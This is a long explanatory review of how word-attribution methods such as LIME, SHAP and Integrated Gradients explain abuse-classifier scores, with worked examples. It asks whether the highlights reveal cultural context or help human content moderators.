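# Word-attribution explanations of abuse classifiers: what they show about cultural context and whether they help content moderators

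## How abuse classifiers and word highlights are used in moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay up on a social network, a forum or a news site's comment page. Large platforms receive more posts than any staff could read, so software goes through them first. Much of this software consists of abuse classifiers, which are models that score or label posts for toxicity, hate speech or cyberbullying. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and people can learn very little from those numbers about why a given comment scored high. Researchers have therefore built methods that trace a score back to the words in the post. These methods give each word (or piece of a word) a number, called a word attribution, that measures how much it moved the classifier's score for that post. A highlight shows these numbers to a person as coloured or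 marked words.

### One comment, from score to appeal

*X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark for explainable hate speech detection in several languages, includes a Hindi comment that translates roughly as "whoever feels the chilli can comment too, dogs have permission to bark". "Feeling the chilli" means taking offence, and telling people they bark is a serious insult in Hindi. Suppose someone leaves this comment under a stranger's video.

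The classifier returns a score from 0 to 1, such as 0.72, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform acts. That choice is more a matter of policy than of science. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the customary 0.5 for a toxicity classifier that they tested on 4,000 comments from news sites. It classified 94 percent of them correctly, only slightly better than the 92 percent that approving every comment would have achieved. Of the 314 comments it flagged, 118 were harmless by the dataset's labels, and it missed 120 toxic ones. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless comments but miss more abusive ones.

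Small forums also have to choose thresholds. Discourse, which makes forum software, has a plugin for Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective API, that lets administrators set the thresholds themselves. According to the plugin's guide, friendly swearing easily exceeds the threshold on the standard model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents that Perspective has been the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Social Media Today reports that Meta now wants greater confidence of a violation before its automated systems act on less severe cases.

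In Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the classifier only predicts, and a separate system then deletes a post that scores above the threshold, demotes it or sends it to a human review team. Meta (2024) ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than in order of arrival, so the chilli comment would probably wait a while. A reviewer then compares it with Meta's written policy, the Community Standards. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) says that possible bullying goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass a hard case up to policy specialists.

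If the reviewer removes the comment, its author gets a notice and can ask for another review. Some laws require the notice to include reasons. At Meta, if a second reviewer agrees with the removal, that decision is final within the company. If the second reviewer disagrees, a third makes the company's final decision (Meta, *Appealed content*, 2022). Software also does some of this reviewing. The author can then appeal most removals to the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions (Meta, *How to appeal to the Oversight Board*, 2024).

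Much of this assumes that people are available to look, but platforms are employing fewer of them. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports such cuts at TikTok. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a Decoder article relaying the Financial Times, reports that large language models now handle roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, and that the company plans to pass 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. Meta reports that on average its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that staff told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy on Hindi idioms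 gets worse. Meta also promises, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that people will keep the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions. If they do, posts like the chilli comment should make up a larger share of what the remaining reviewers see.

### What the coloured words can answer

The reviewer may also see a highlight, with "dogs" in deep red, "bark" in pale pink and the other words left plain. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) describes a common way to produce these colours, called LIME, which deletes words from the comment, runs the classifier again and measures how far the score moves. If deleting "dogs" lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.35, "dogs" gets a large number, shown as deep red. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two other widely used methods, calculate their numbers differently, but the highlights look much the same.

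Plots of word attributions can also display the words incorrectly. Zia and Malik ran text-recognition software on the word labels in standard SHAP and LIME plots for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are all written from right to left. Letters came out reversed, disconnected or both, and the character error rate ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, where 0 would be a perfect reading. The attribution numbers behind the plots were valid. An update to the plotting library in mid-2026 fixed the default for Arabic and Persian, but not for every language or for older installations.

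Even if the display works, a reviewer looking at the red word might want to know what moved the classifier, why the comment is abusive, or whether to take it down. These questions are easy to confuse, and an attribution method computes an answer only to the first. The comment is abusive because the writer is calling anyone who objects a barking dog, and recognizing that takes knowledge of Hindi and of people. Whether to remove it depends on what the policy forbids, whom the writer means, and perhaps whether the two people are old friends who usually talk this way.

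Researchers grade highlights on two scales that at least partly follow this split. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier relied on. Researchers often test it by removing the highlighted words and measuring how far the classifier's confidence drops. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the words that people would give as reasons. Researchers usually test it by comparing the highlight with a human rationale, the words that an annotator marked as the reason for a label. For the chilli comment, the annotator marked the chilli phrase, "dogs" and "bark". A highlight on "dogs" alone would do poorly on plausibility but could still be entirely faithful if the classifier had learned only that "dogs" tends to appear in rude comments. The reverse is also possible and arguably worse for a moderator, because a highlight on exactly the right words can make the classifier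 seem to understand the comment when it relied on something else.

An attribution method can score well on one of these scales and worse on the other. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on English and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English) posts, using four attribution methods in turn and penalizing attributions that differed from human rationales. On Hinglish, LIME came closest to the annotators, with an overlap of 0.27 (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked). Integrated Gradients reached at most 0.14. Yet removing the words that Integrated Gradients highlighted cut the classifier's confidence by as much as 0.82, against 0.45 at best for LIME. A platform would therefore choose Integrated Gradients to find out what its classifier was doing, but LIME to give moderators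 highlights they would agree with.

Neither scale measures whether a highlight answers the reviewer's remaining questions. A moderator who knows no Hindi could see a highlight with perfect overlap, marking exactly the right words, and still not know why those words are hurtful.

### Bullying, hate speech and toxicity

"Abusive" covers toxic language, hate speech and cyberbullying, which call for different evidence. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, a survey by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to disrupt a conversation or drive people out of it. The definition of hate speech in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language about a person or group on grounds such as religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. According to the same page,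 international law has no universal definition. Cyberbullying is deliberate aggression through online media, usually against one victim. Huang and colleagues identify it by repetition and by the victim's weaker position.

The chilli comment is toxic on almost any reading. Whether it is hate speech depends on whom "dogs" refers to. No one can tell from the comment alone whether it is cyberbullying, because someone could send the same words once to a film star or every evening to a classmate.

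This is a problem for much of the research on "cyberbullying detection". Kumar (2025), in *A Hybrid DeBERTa and Gated Broad Learning System for Cyberbullying Detection*, defines cyberbullying by intent, repetition and power imbalance, but trains and tests a classifier on datasets that label posts one at a time. Kumar lists "Thanks for ruining my day with your brilliant insights" as an error, because the dataset labels it as bullying and the classifier missed it. Kumar reasonably attributes the error to sarcasm, but a human reader would also have trouble judging the sentence, because between friends it is banter. The data doesn't include the relationship or the earlier messages, so word highlights can't show them.

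Some researchers have tried to include the history. *AI-Enabled User-Specific Cyberbullying Severity Detection with Explainability* (Prama, Amrin and colleagues, 2025) used data on 400 adolescents, with up to 100 messages to each over 90 days, along with facts about the recipient such as age, gender and previous bullying. This is much closer to the definition. However, the team computed the severity labels with a formula that added a sentiment score, matches with a list of bullying terms, and a weighted sum of the recipient's vulnerabilities, in which previous bullying had the largest weight. When SHAP and LIME rank a history of bullying as important, the result may simply reflect the formula.

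### Whom a post attacks, and what outsiders miss

The target of a post is the person or group it attacks, and a post can name a group without attacking it. Kumar shows a LIME explanation in which "Islam", "learn" and "racism" pushed a post toward the bullying label while "about" pushed it away from that label. A bigot might use all four words, but so might someone telling a neighbour to learn about Islam before repeating racist stories. "Islam" is an identity term, a word that names a social group and is not itself a slur. Highlighting it in red does not show whether Muslims are the target, the topic or the people the writer is defending.

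Attacks can also leave their target unnamed. Kumar found high average attributions for "people like you" and "your kind", whose target can be identified only from the surrounding conversation, if at all. People objecting to abuse can also use "people like you". The classifier flagged "People like you make me sick. This behavior needs to stop immediately", which the dataset treats as a reply to someone else's abuse.

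A reader often needs more than the conversation. Cultural subtext is meaning that a reader gets only from knowledge of a community's language, history or customs, and for moderation it comes in roughly three forms:

- **Dialect and in-group use.** The chilli idiom belongs here, and so do reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. Meta notes that a historical racial slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, and it sometimes gives reviewers extra context on such words.
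- **Coded words.** These are words, numbers or emoji that look harmless to outsiders and stand for a group or a threat among those who know. Meta says that its newest systems can follow regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. The early success it describes, however, is the detection of a fake sporting-goods shop from its logo, prices and web address, which is some way from coded hate.
- **References to local people or events.** One of the comments that Dhara and Sheth's classifier wrongly flagged has "Lady" Hillary looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". A reader who remembers that Hillary Clinton called half of Donald Trump's supporters "deplorables" in 2016 will see a commenter wearing the insult as a badge. Without that memory, "deplorable" is just a harsh word.

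### The two claims

Researchers often claim that highlights do more than describe the classifier. One claim is that they reveal cultural context, so that a person who lacks the background would learn from the marked words whom the post attacks or what it means to people who have that background. The other is that highlights help moderators make better decisions than they would with only the post and its score.

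Qureshi and colleagues conclude that training with attention- or gradient-based attributions captures "culturally specific cues" that perturbation methods such as LIME often miss, and that it offers a path to more accountable multilingual moderation. The evidence for the cultural claim is thin, resting on example posts in which LIME, working with whole words, missed part of a compound slur while the other methods marked fragments of it. Finding a slur inside a longer word is useful, but it is closer to recognizing spelling than to understanding implied meaning. The claim also fits poorly with their own measurements, in which LIME matched the Hinglish annotators best. As for moderation, they measured the classifiers' accuracy, the overlap with annotators, the drop in confidence and the agreement between methods, none of which involves a moderator's decision.

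Dhara and Sheth likewise suggest, based on their own reading of selected cases, that explanations can foster moderation with "humans in the loop". Kumar considers local explanations particularly valuable in borderline cases and for spotting misclassifications. This is plausible, since a moderator who saw "deplorable" highlighted in red and got the joke could quickly overrule the classifier. But the moderator would be supplying the cultural knowledge, and the highlight would only show where the classifier went wrong. Highlights could therefore improve decisions even if the claim about cultural context is false.

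## What attribution methods compute and what their scores leave out

Whether highlighted words can show whom a post attacks depends partly on how the attribution method calculates each word's score. Suppose that two abuse classifiers, A and B, both score "Immigrants are parasites" 0.95, and that someone deletes one or both nouns, always keeping "are", and runs the classifiers again. The scores are made up, but real classifiers could behave like either A or B.

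| Words left in | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| are | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| immigrants are | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| are parasites | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| immigrants are parasites | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Classifier A's score barely changes for "immigrants" alone but rises sharply when "immigrants" and "parasites" appear together, so A comes closer to recognizing an attack on a group. Classifier B adds 0.275 for "immigrants" whether or not "parasites" is there. If B does the same in other sentences, a harmless comment that would otherwise score 0.30 rises to 0.575 when it mentions immigrants, above the customary threshold of 0.5. A moderator would want to know which kind of classifier had flagged a post.

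### Methods that delete words

Occlusion, the simplest method, deletes one word at a time. If $f(x)$ is the score of the post and $f(x_{-i})$ is its score without word $i$, then

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

For A, "immigrants" gets 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 and "parasites" gets 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. These add up to 1.35, more than the entire score, because the effect of the two nouns together is counted once for each noun. Occlusion can also give words too little credit. If a post contains two insults and either one is enough for a score of 0.95, deleting one changes nothing, so both get zero. Occlusion needs only the classifier's output, and a post of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs of the classifier.

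LIME deletes words in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe each masked copy of the post as a row of ones and zeros, $z$, with a 1 for every word that stays. They run the classifier on all the copies, give more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fit the linear formula that best predicts the scores:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

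Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitted $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$, and a limit on the number of words keeps the result readable. LIME also needs only the classifier's outputs, though often thousands of them.

If all four copies in the example have equal weight, LIME gives "immigrants" 0.275 and "parasites" 0.625 for both classifiers. If the full sentence has weight 1, each copy missing one noun 0.5 and the copy missing both 0.1, the values for A rise to 0.41 and 0.76. The values for B stay the same because a linear formula fits B exactly. With equal weights, the formula misses each of A's four scores by 0.11. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits, which here would be an easy way to warn them that A does more than add up words.

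SHAP replaces LIME's choice of weights with a principle. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players here are the words, which join an empty post one after another. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

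$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. For A, "immigrants" adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after "parasites", an average of 0.275. "Parasites" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.85 if it comes after "immigrants", an average of 0.625. For B, "immigrants" adds 0.275 and "parasites" adds 0.625 in either order, so the averages are the same as for A.

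Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions. The contributions must add up to the score (local accuracy), absent features must get zero (missingness), and a word's number must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). The price is computation. A twelve-word comment has 4,096 subsets and a thirty-word comment over a billion. Kernel SHAP therefore runs a sample of subsets and fits a LIME-style linear formula, with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values:

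$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of words that stay. Like LIME, it works from outside the model. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) applied SHAP to commercial moderation services, using a mask token in place of each missing word.

The formula doesn't define what it means for a word to be "missing". Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected score given the words in $S$, and usually approximate it by treating the features as independent, although words in a sentence are not. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this definition is often the most consequential choice in the calculation. The reference point also matters. Mosca (2020), in *Explainability of Hate Speech Detection Models*, trained a classifier on tweets, about three quarters of which were labelled "offensive", and used 200 random tweets as the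 reference. Their average score for "offensive" was almost 0.85. When the classifier called a tweet offensive with 94 percent confidence, the attributions of all its words therefore added up to only about 0.09. The same words might have had far larger attributions if the reference had been an empty post.

### Integrated Gradients and attention

Integrated Gradients requires access to the inside of the network. A neural network represents each word piece as a list of numbers called an embedding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline in which all these numbers are zero and move in a straight line to the embeddings of the actual post. At each step they compute the gradient, meaning how fast the score would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. The attribution is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance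 travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the post. In practice 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so a developer can check the result by adding them up.

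In the example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (noun absent) to 1 (noun present). The simplest formula that fits A's four scores exactly is $0.05 + 0.05x_1 + 0.40x_2 + 0.45x_1x_2$. Its gradient for "immigrants" is $0.05 + 0.45x_2$, which averages 0.275 along the line. The average for "parasites" is 0.625. B again gives the same averages.

Real networks can curve differently between those points, and then Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the inputs, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They also concede that the all-zero baseline corresponds to no real text,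 though they find it works well.

Attention weights already exist inside many networks, which makes them tempting to display. In the classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied, an encoder first turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$. The network then computes a weight for each word and averages the vectors:

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}(\varphi(h, Q)), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

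where $\varphi$ measures how well each vector matches a query $Q$, softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and $\theta$ and $\sigma$ turn the average into a prediction. Since the weights are never negative, they cannot show that a word lowered the score. The vectors are a further problem. By the time the network weights the vector for "parasites", the encoder may have mixed information about "immigrants" into it.

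Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which most of the attention fell on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputes that such results rule out attention as an explanation. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply found that these artificial weights do not work as reliably as learned ones. But it also found that on some datasets equal weights for every word did about as well as learned weights, as *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts. Attention weights can't explain much on those datasets. Both papers mostly tested recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers now in common use. For transformers, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*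 (2026) found that tracing attention through all the layers often emphasized punctuation, stopwords and the marker that represents the whole text.

### From word pieces to coloured words

Most current classifiers split words into pieces before processing them. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents". Colouring a whole word therefore requires merging the scores for its pieces, a step that *Inseq* (2023), a paper on an attribution toolkit, calls "fundamental but often overlooked".

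Papers differ in how they combine the scores of a word's pieces into one score for the word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them, *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the largest, and *More Than Words* averages them. Suppose a classifier splits "parasites" into "para", which scores 0.500, and "sites", which scores 0.125. The word then gets 0.625 by adding, 0.500 by taking the largest, or 0.3125 by averaging. Averaging makes it look hardly more important than "immigrants", which scores 0.275. Only adding ensures that the scores still sum to the change in the classifier's score.

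Gradient methods need another merging step before this one, because they produce a number for each dimension of the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two common rules, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). If the numbers for a word's two dimensions are 0.3 and −0.3, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is 0.42. The norm discards the sign, so it can't show whether the word raised or lowered the score. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* that the choice of rule affected how well attributions exposed biased hate speech predictions.

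Splitting words into more pieces also makes the scores harder to calculate. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that there are then more combinations to test, so a fixed number of runs may produce less faithful scores. This probably matters most for dialect, unusual spellings and languages that were rare in the data used to create the splitting rules, because these tend to break into more pieces.

Finally, some displays either mark a word or leave it plain. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which classifies requests to chatbots, adds up SHAP values for each word and marks those above a cutoff. It tunes the cutoff to best match existing word labels. A cutoff of 0.3 would mark "parasites" but not "immigrants", so the highlight would omit the group under attack.

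### One highlight for two classifiers

Here is what the methods give for the two classifiers, with the attribution of "immigrants" before that of "parasites":

| Method | Needs from the model | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.275, 0.625 |
| LIME, equal weights | Scores | 0.275, 0.625 | 0.275, 0.625 |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | Scores | 0.41, 0.76 | 0.275, 0.625 |
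| Shapley values | Scores | 0.275, 0.625 | 0.275, 0.625 |
| Integrated Gradients, simplest formula | Gradients | 0.275, 0.625 | 0.275, 0.625 |
| Attention | Internal weights | Not determined by the scores | Not determined by the scores |

With Shapley values, a moderator would see the same pink "immigrants" and the same red "parasites" whether the classifier reacts to the combination of the two words or adds points for any mention of immigrants. The moderator could therefore take the pink word as a sign that the classifier identified the target or as a sign of bias.

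Occlusion distinguishes the two classifiers here, but only for a reader who can see the numbers. A total of 1.35 is impossible for a classifier that simply adds up words, because its score cannot exceed 1. On-screen highlighting would show the difference only as a slightly darker pink.

The exact tie also depends on the scale. Many tools attribute log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of the probability $p$. On that scale the Shapley values are 1.95 and 3.94 for A and 2.21 and 3.68 for B, so the scores of A and B still look similar. One can just as easily construct two classifiers that tie exactly in log-odds.

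A classifier's behaviour on a post of $n$ words consists of $2^n$ scores, one for each subset of the words. Shapley values and the starting score reduce these to $n+1$ numbers. For two words, four numbers become three, and the information about how the words work together is lost. For a twelve-word comment, 4,096 numbers become 13. Some compression is unavoidable if a person is going to read the result, but a sentence is often abusive because of how its words combine.

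Attributions are still good at exposing crude mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that was 94 percent accurate at separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, nearly always in posts about atheism. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason for a classification without knowing how the classifier combined the words.

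### What lies outside the words

All these attributions depend only on the model, the text and the baseline (or another stand-in for missing words). If two people post the same sentence, a text-only classifier receives the same input and gives each masked copy the same score both times, so the highlights are identical. This happens even if the sentence contains a reclaimed slur that is friendly from one writer and threatening from another, as in an example from Mosca.

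Attribution methods also don't score background knowledge separately, though a classifier may well have picked some up in training. For example, a classifier could learn from enough hateful posts that "skypes" has served as a code word for Jews, and the word would then get a high attribution. But the attribution would look the same if the classifier had merely learned that people who mention Skype are often annoyed. In Mosca's tests, two spellings of the same racial slur pushed the score in opposite directions in two tweets, and the attributions did not show why.

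Attribution methods can't highlight an allusion that the classifier misses entirely. Suppose the classifier gives a post about "skypes" a score of 0.06 and gives every masked copy 0.06 as well. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP then return zero for every word. This weakens the claim that highlights reveal cultural context, because outsiders need the most help with posts like this one. The classifier also wouldn't flag the post for review, so a moderator would see it only if a user reported it.

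Sometimes the meaning is in the text but not in any particular word. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images. If a model labels photographs as retro because of their sepia tone, LIME can't explain that by the presence or absence of patches, since the tone covers the whole image. Sarcasm can be like this when the situation turns an ordinary compliment into an insult.

### The impossibility theorems

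*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proves that a large family of attribution formulas can't solve these problems. Its main result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change from the baseline score. It is linear if, when a model is a weighted sum of two others, the model's attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. In the worst case, using such a method's attributions to infer how the model behaves is no better than random guessing.

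For example, suppose a model has a single input, and its score is 0.05 at the baseline and 0.95 at the actual input. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.90, the difference between the two scores, whatever the curve between them looks like. The curve may be rising, falling or flat at the actual input, so the attribution doesn't show what a small change would do. With more inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, but a flexible model can still behave differently near the input and have the same attributions, if differences farther away offset the change.

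The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a class of models rich enough to allow this compensation. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. The continuity assumption fits embeddings better than deleted words, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, not text. The theorem also proves only that attributions can fail, not that they fail for every classifier. Shapley values would be perfectly informative for a text classifier that only added up a score for each word. But a moderator can't tell from the highlight whether the classifier works that way, as A and B show without any continuous inputs.

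Other impossibility results concern features that overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. Suppose "immigrants" and "border" usually occur together, and two equally good classifiers rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that follows each classifier changes from one to the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays fixed is wrong about one of them, and one that declares a tie is not complete. After a platform retrains its classifier, the person handling an appeal could therefore see different words highlighted from those the first reviewer saw, even though the score hardly changed. Researchers have also measured wide disagreement between attribution methods applied to the same classifier.

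As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. This works well for A and B. To find out whether mentioning immigrants is enough to raise the score, one can run "immigrants are" and get 0.10 or 0.325. A few ordinary sentences, such as "immigrants are my neighbours", would make the test more convincing. A developer could easily do this, though a moderator with a long queue probably couldn't. Repeated queries also answer only questions about the classifier, so they can't explain an idiom that it never learned.

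### Scoring combinations of words

Sundararajan and colleagues say openly that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs. An obvious reply is to score the interactions as well. For two words, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For A this is 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.45. For B it is 0.95 − 0.325 − 0.675 + 0.05 = 0. In a longer post, the Shapley interaction index averages the same difference over all subsets of the other words:

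$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

Software for this exists. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a version of SHAP that estimates the index for models built from decision trees. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Hessians, which uses second derivatives.

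Interaction scores recover what the highlight lost in the example, but they are harder to show to people. A twelve-word comment has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and it isn't clear how to colour a pair. The scores also depend on the scale. If a classifier starts at a probability of 0.05, and one word adds 2 to the log-odds and another adds 3, the interaction is zero in log-odds but 0.14 in probability, because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds. A small interaction score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier treats a pair differently from its two words taken separately.

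Even a large interaction score doesn't prove that the classifier recognized an attack. One of Mosca's classifiers receives only a list of which words occur, without their order. Such a classifier could easily have an interaction of 0.45 between "immigrants" and "parasites". It would have to give "immigrants are parasites" and "are immigrants parasites" the same score, although one is an assertion and the other a question. It also couldn't distinguish "parasites harm immigrants" from "immigrants harm parasites". Interaction scores can show that a classifier uses two words together, which is an improvement over separate scores, but they don't show what relation, if any, it found between them.

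*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and proposes networks that score groups instead. A group score makes sense for an idiom, whose words mean little separately. But it doesn't replace the interaction score, because it is the same for A and B. Removing both nouns together lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.05 in each case, so the group "immigrants … parasites" gets 0.90.

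### Scoring the author and the conversation

Attribution methods cannot score context that a classifier never receives, but one can build a classifier that receives it. Mosca compared two models on 16,849 tweets, of which 3,378 were labeled "sexism", 1,970 "racism" and the rest neither. The text model used only the words of the tweet. The social model also used the author's vocabulary, taken from all their tweets in the dataset, and their place in a network of who follows whom. The overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.829 with the text model to 0.872 with the social model. For sexism it rose from 0.703 to 0.832, but for racism it rose by only 0.024.

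Mosca then calculated attributions for the context as if the vocabulary and the network were two extra words. To score a feature, the algorithm repeatedly chooses a random subset of the other features, keeping each with probability 0.7, and measures how the model's score changes when it adds that feature. A fixed probability of 0.7 doesn't give Shapley values, which give each subset size equal weight. For A, it would give "immigrants" 0.365 instead of 0.275, but this hardly affects the broad picture. In one tweet labelled "sexism", which accused the feminist writer Jessica Valenti of lying, the text model relied most on the name "Valenti". In the social model, the name's attribution was more than 0.1 lower, and the tweet author's vocabulary strongly affected the decision.

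The method can therefore score context without new mathematics, but what the score means is less clear. The vocabulary comes from all of an author's tweets, and Mosca divided the data into training and test sets at random. With about eight tweets per author on average, many authors probably appear in both sets. The model could then have learned to recognize people who had posted sexist tweets before, rather than how someone's background changes the meaning of a sentence. A record of earlier abuse might be relevant to a moderator as a reason to suspect the writer, but it doesn't help anyone understand the post. The single bar for "vocabulary" also doesn't show which of the author's words mattered. Mosca recognized that Shapley values "only quantify" contributions, and used maps of the network's internal representations to study why the social features helped. On those maps, racist tweets formed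 a small, dense group when the model sorted them by the author's vocabulary.

The follower network contributed less, which Mosca attributes to sparse data, since 824 of the 2,031 users had no connection to anyone else in the dataset. Network information can matter more when there is more of it. *Predicting Anti-Asian Hateful Users on Twitter during COVID-19* (2021) found that whom people followed was more important than what they wrote for predicting which users would be highly hateful. However, that is a prediction about users rather than posts, and a platform that removed posts on that basis would be punishing users for whom they follow.

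Scoring individual connections is a more promising idea, which Mosca describes but leaves for future work. One could delete the link between the sender and the recipient of the chilli comment and see whether the abuse score rises. If it does, the classifier has treated the friendship as a sign of banter, which a moderator could check and might not have noticed. The same approach would work for earlier messages in a conversation. This approach would require a classifier trained on such data, and labels from people who had seen the relationship as well as the post.

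Shared history and in-group meanings are harder to turn into inputs. *Interpretable Multi-Modal Hate Speech Detection* (2021) comes closest, with a classifier that receives textual, social and cultural features and shows an attention score for each. Several tweets with a high score for social context contained code words such as "skypes" and "yahoos". These are hand-picked examples from a dataset with few such words. A moderator can't learn from the score what "skypes" means, but a high score beside an apparently pointless complaint about Skype is a reason to look the word up.

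## Tests of highlights against the classifier and against human annotators

Researchers grade highlights with a handful of formulas, and "Immigrants are parasites" is short enough to work through the main ones. Suppose a tool marks only "parasites", while annotators marked both nouns as their reasons for calling the sentence abusive. If $H$ is the set of highlighted words and $R$ is the human rationale, the usual measures of plausibility are

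$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}, \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|H \cap R|}{|H| + |R|}$$

The annotators marked "immigrants" and "parasites", but the highlight includes only "parasites". One of the two marked words is in both sets, so IoU (intersection over union) is 0.50. Precision is 1 because the annotators also marked the highlighted word, and recall is 0.5 because the highlight includes only one of their two words. Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67.

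The usual measures of faithfulness ignore the annotators and run the classifier again:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus H), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(H)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after someone deletes the highlighted words, so a high number is good. Sufficiency is the fall after someone deletes everything else, so a low number is good, despite the name. Here are the results for the made-up classifiers A and B, again always keeping "are":

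| Highlight | IoU | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (A, B) | Sufficiency (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parasites | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85, 0.625 | 0.50, 0.275 |
| immigrants, parasites | 1 | 1 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0 |

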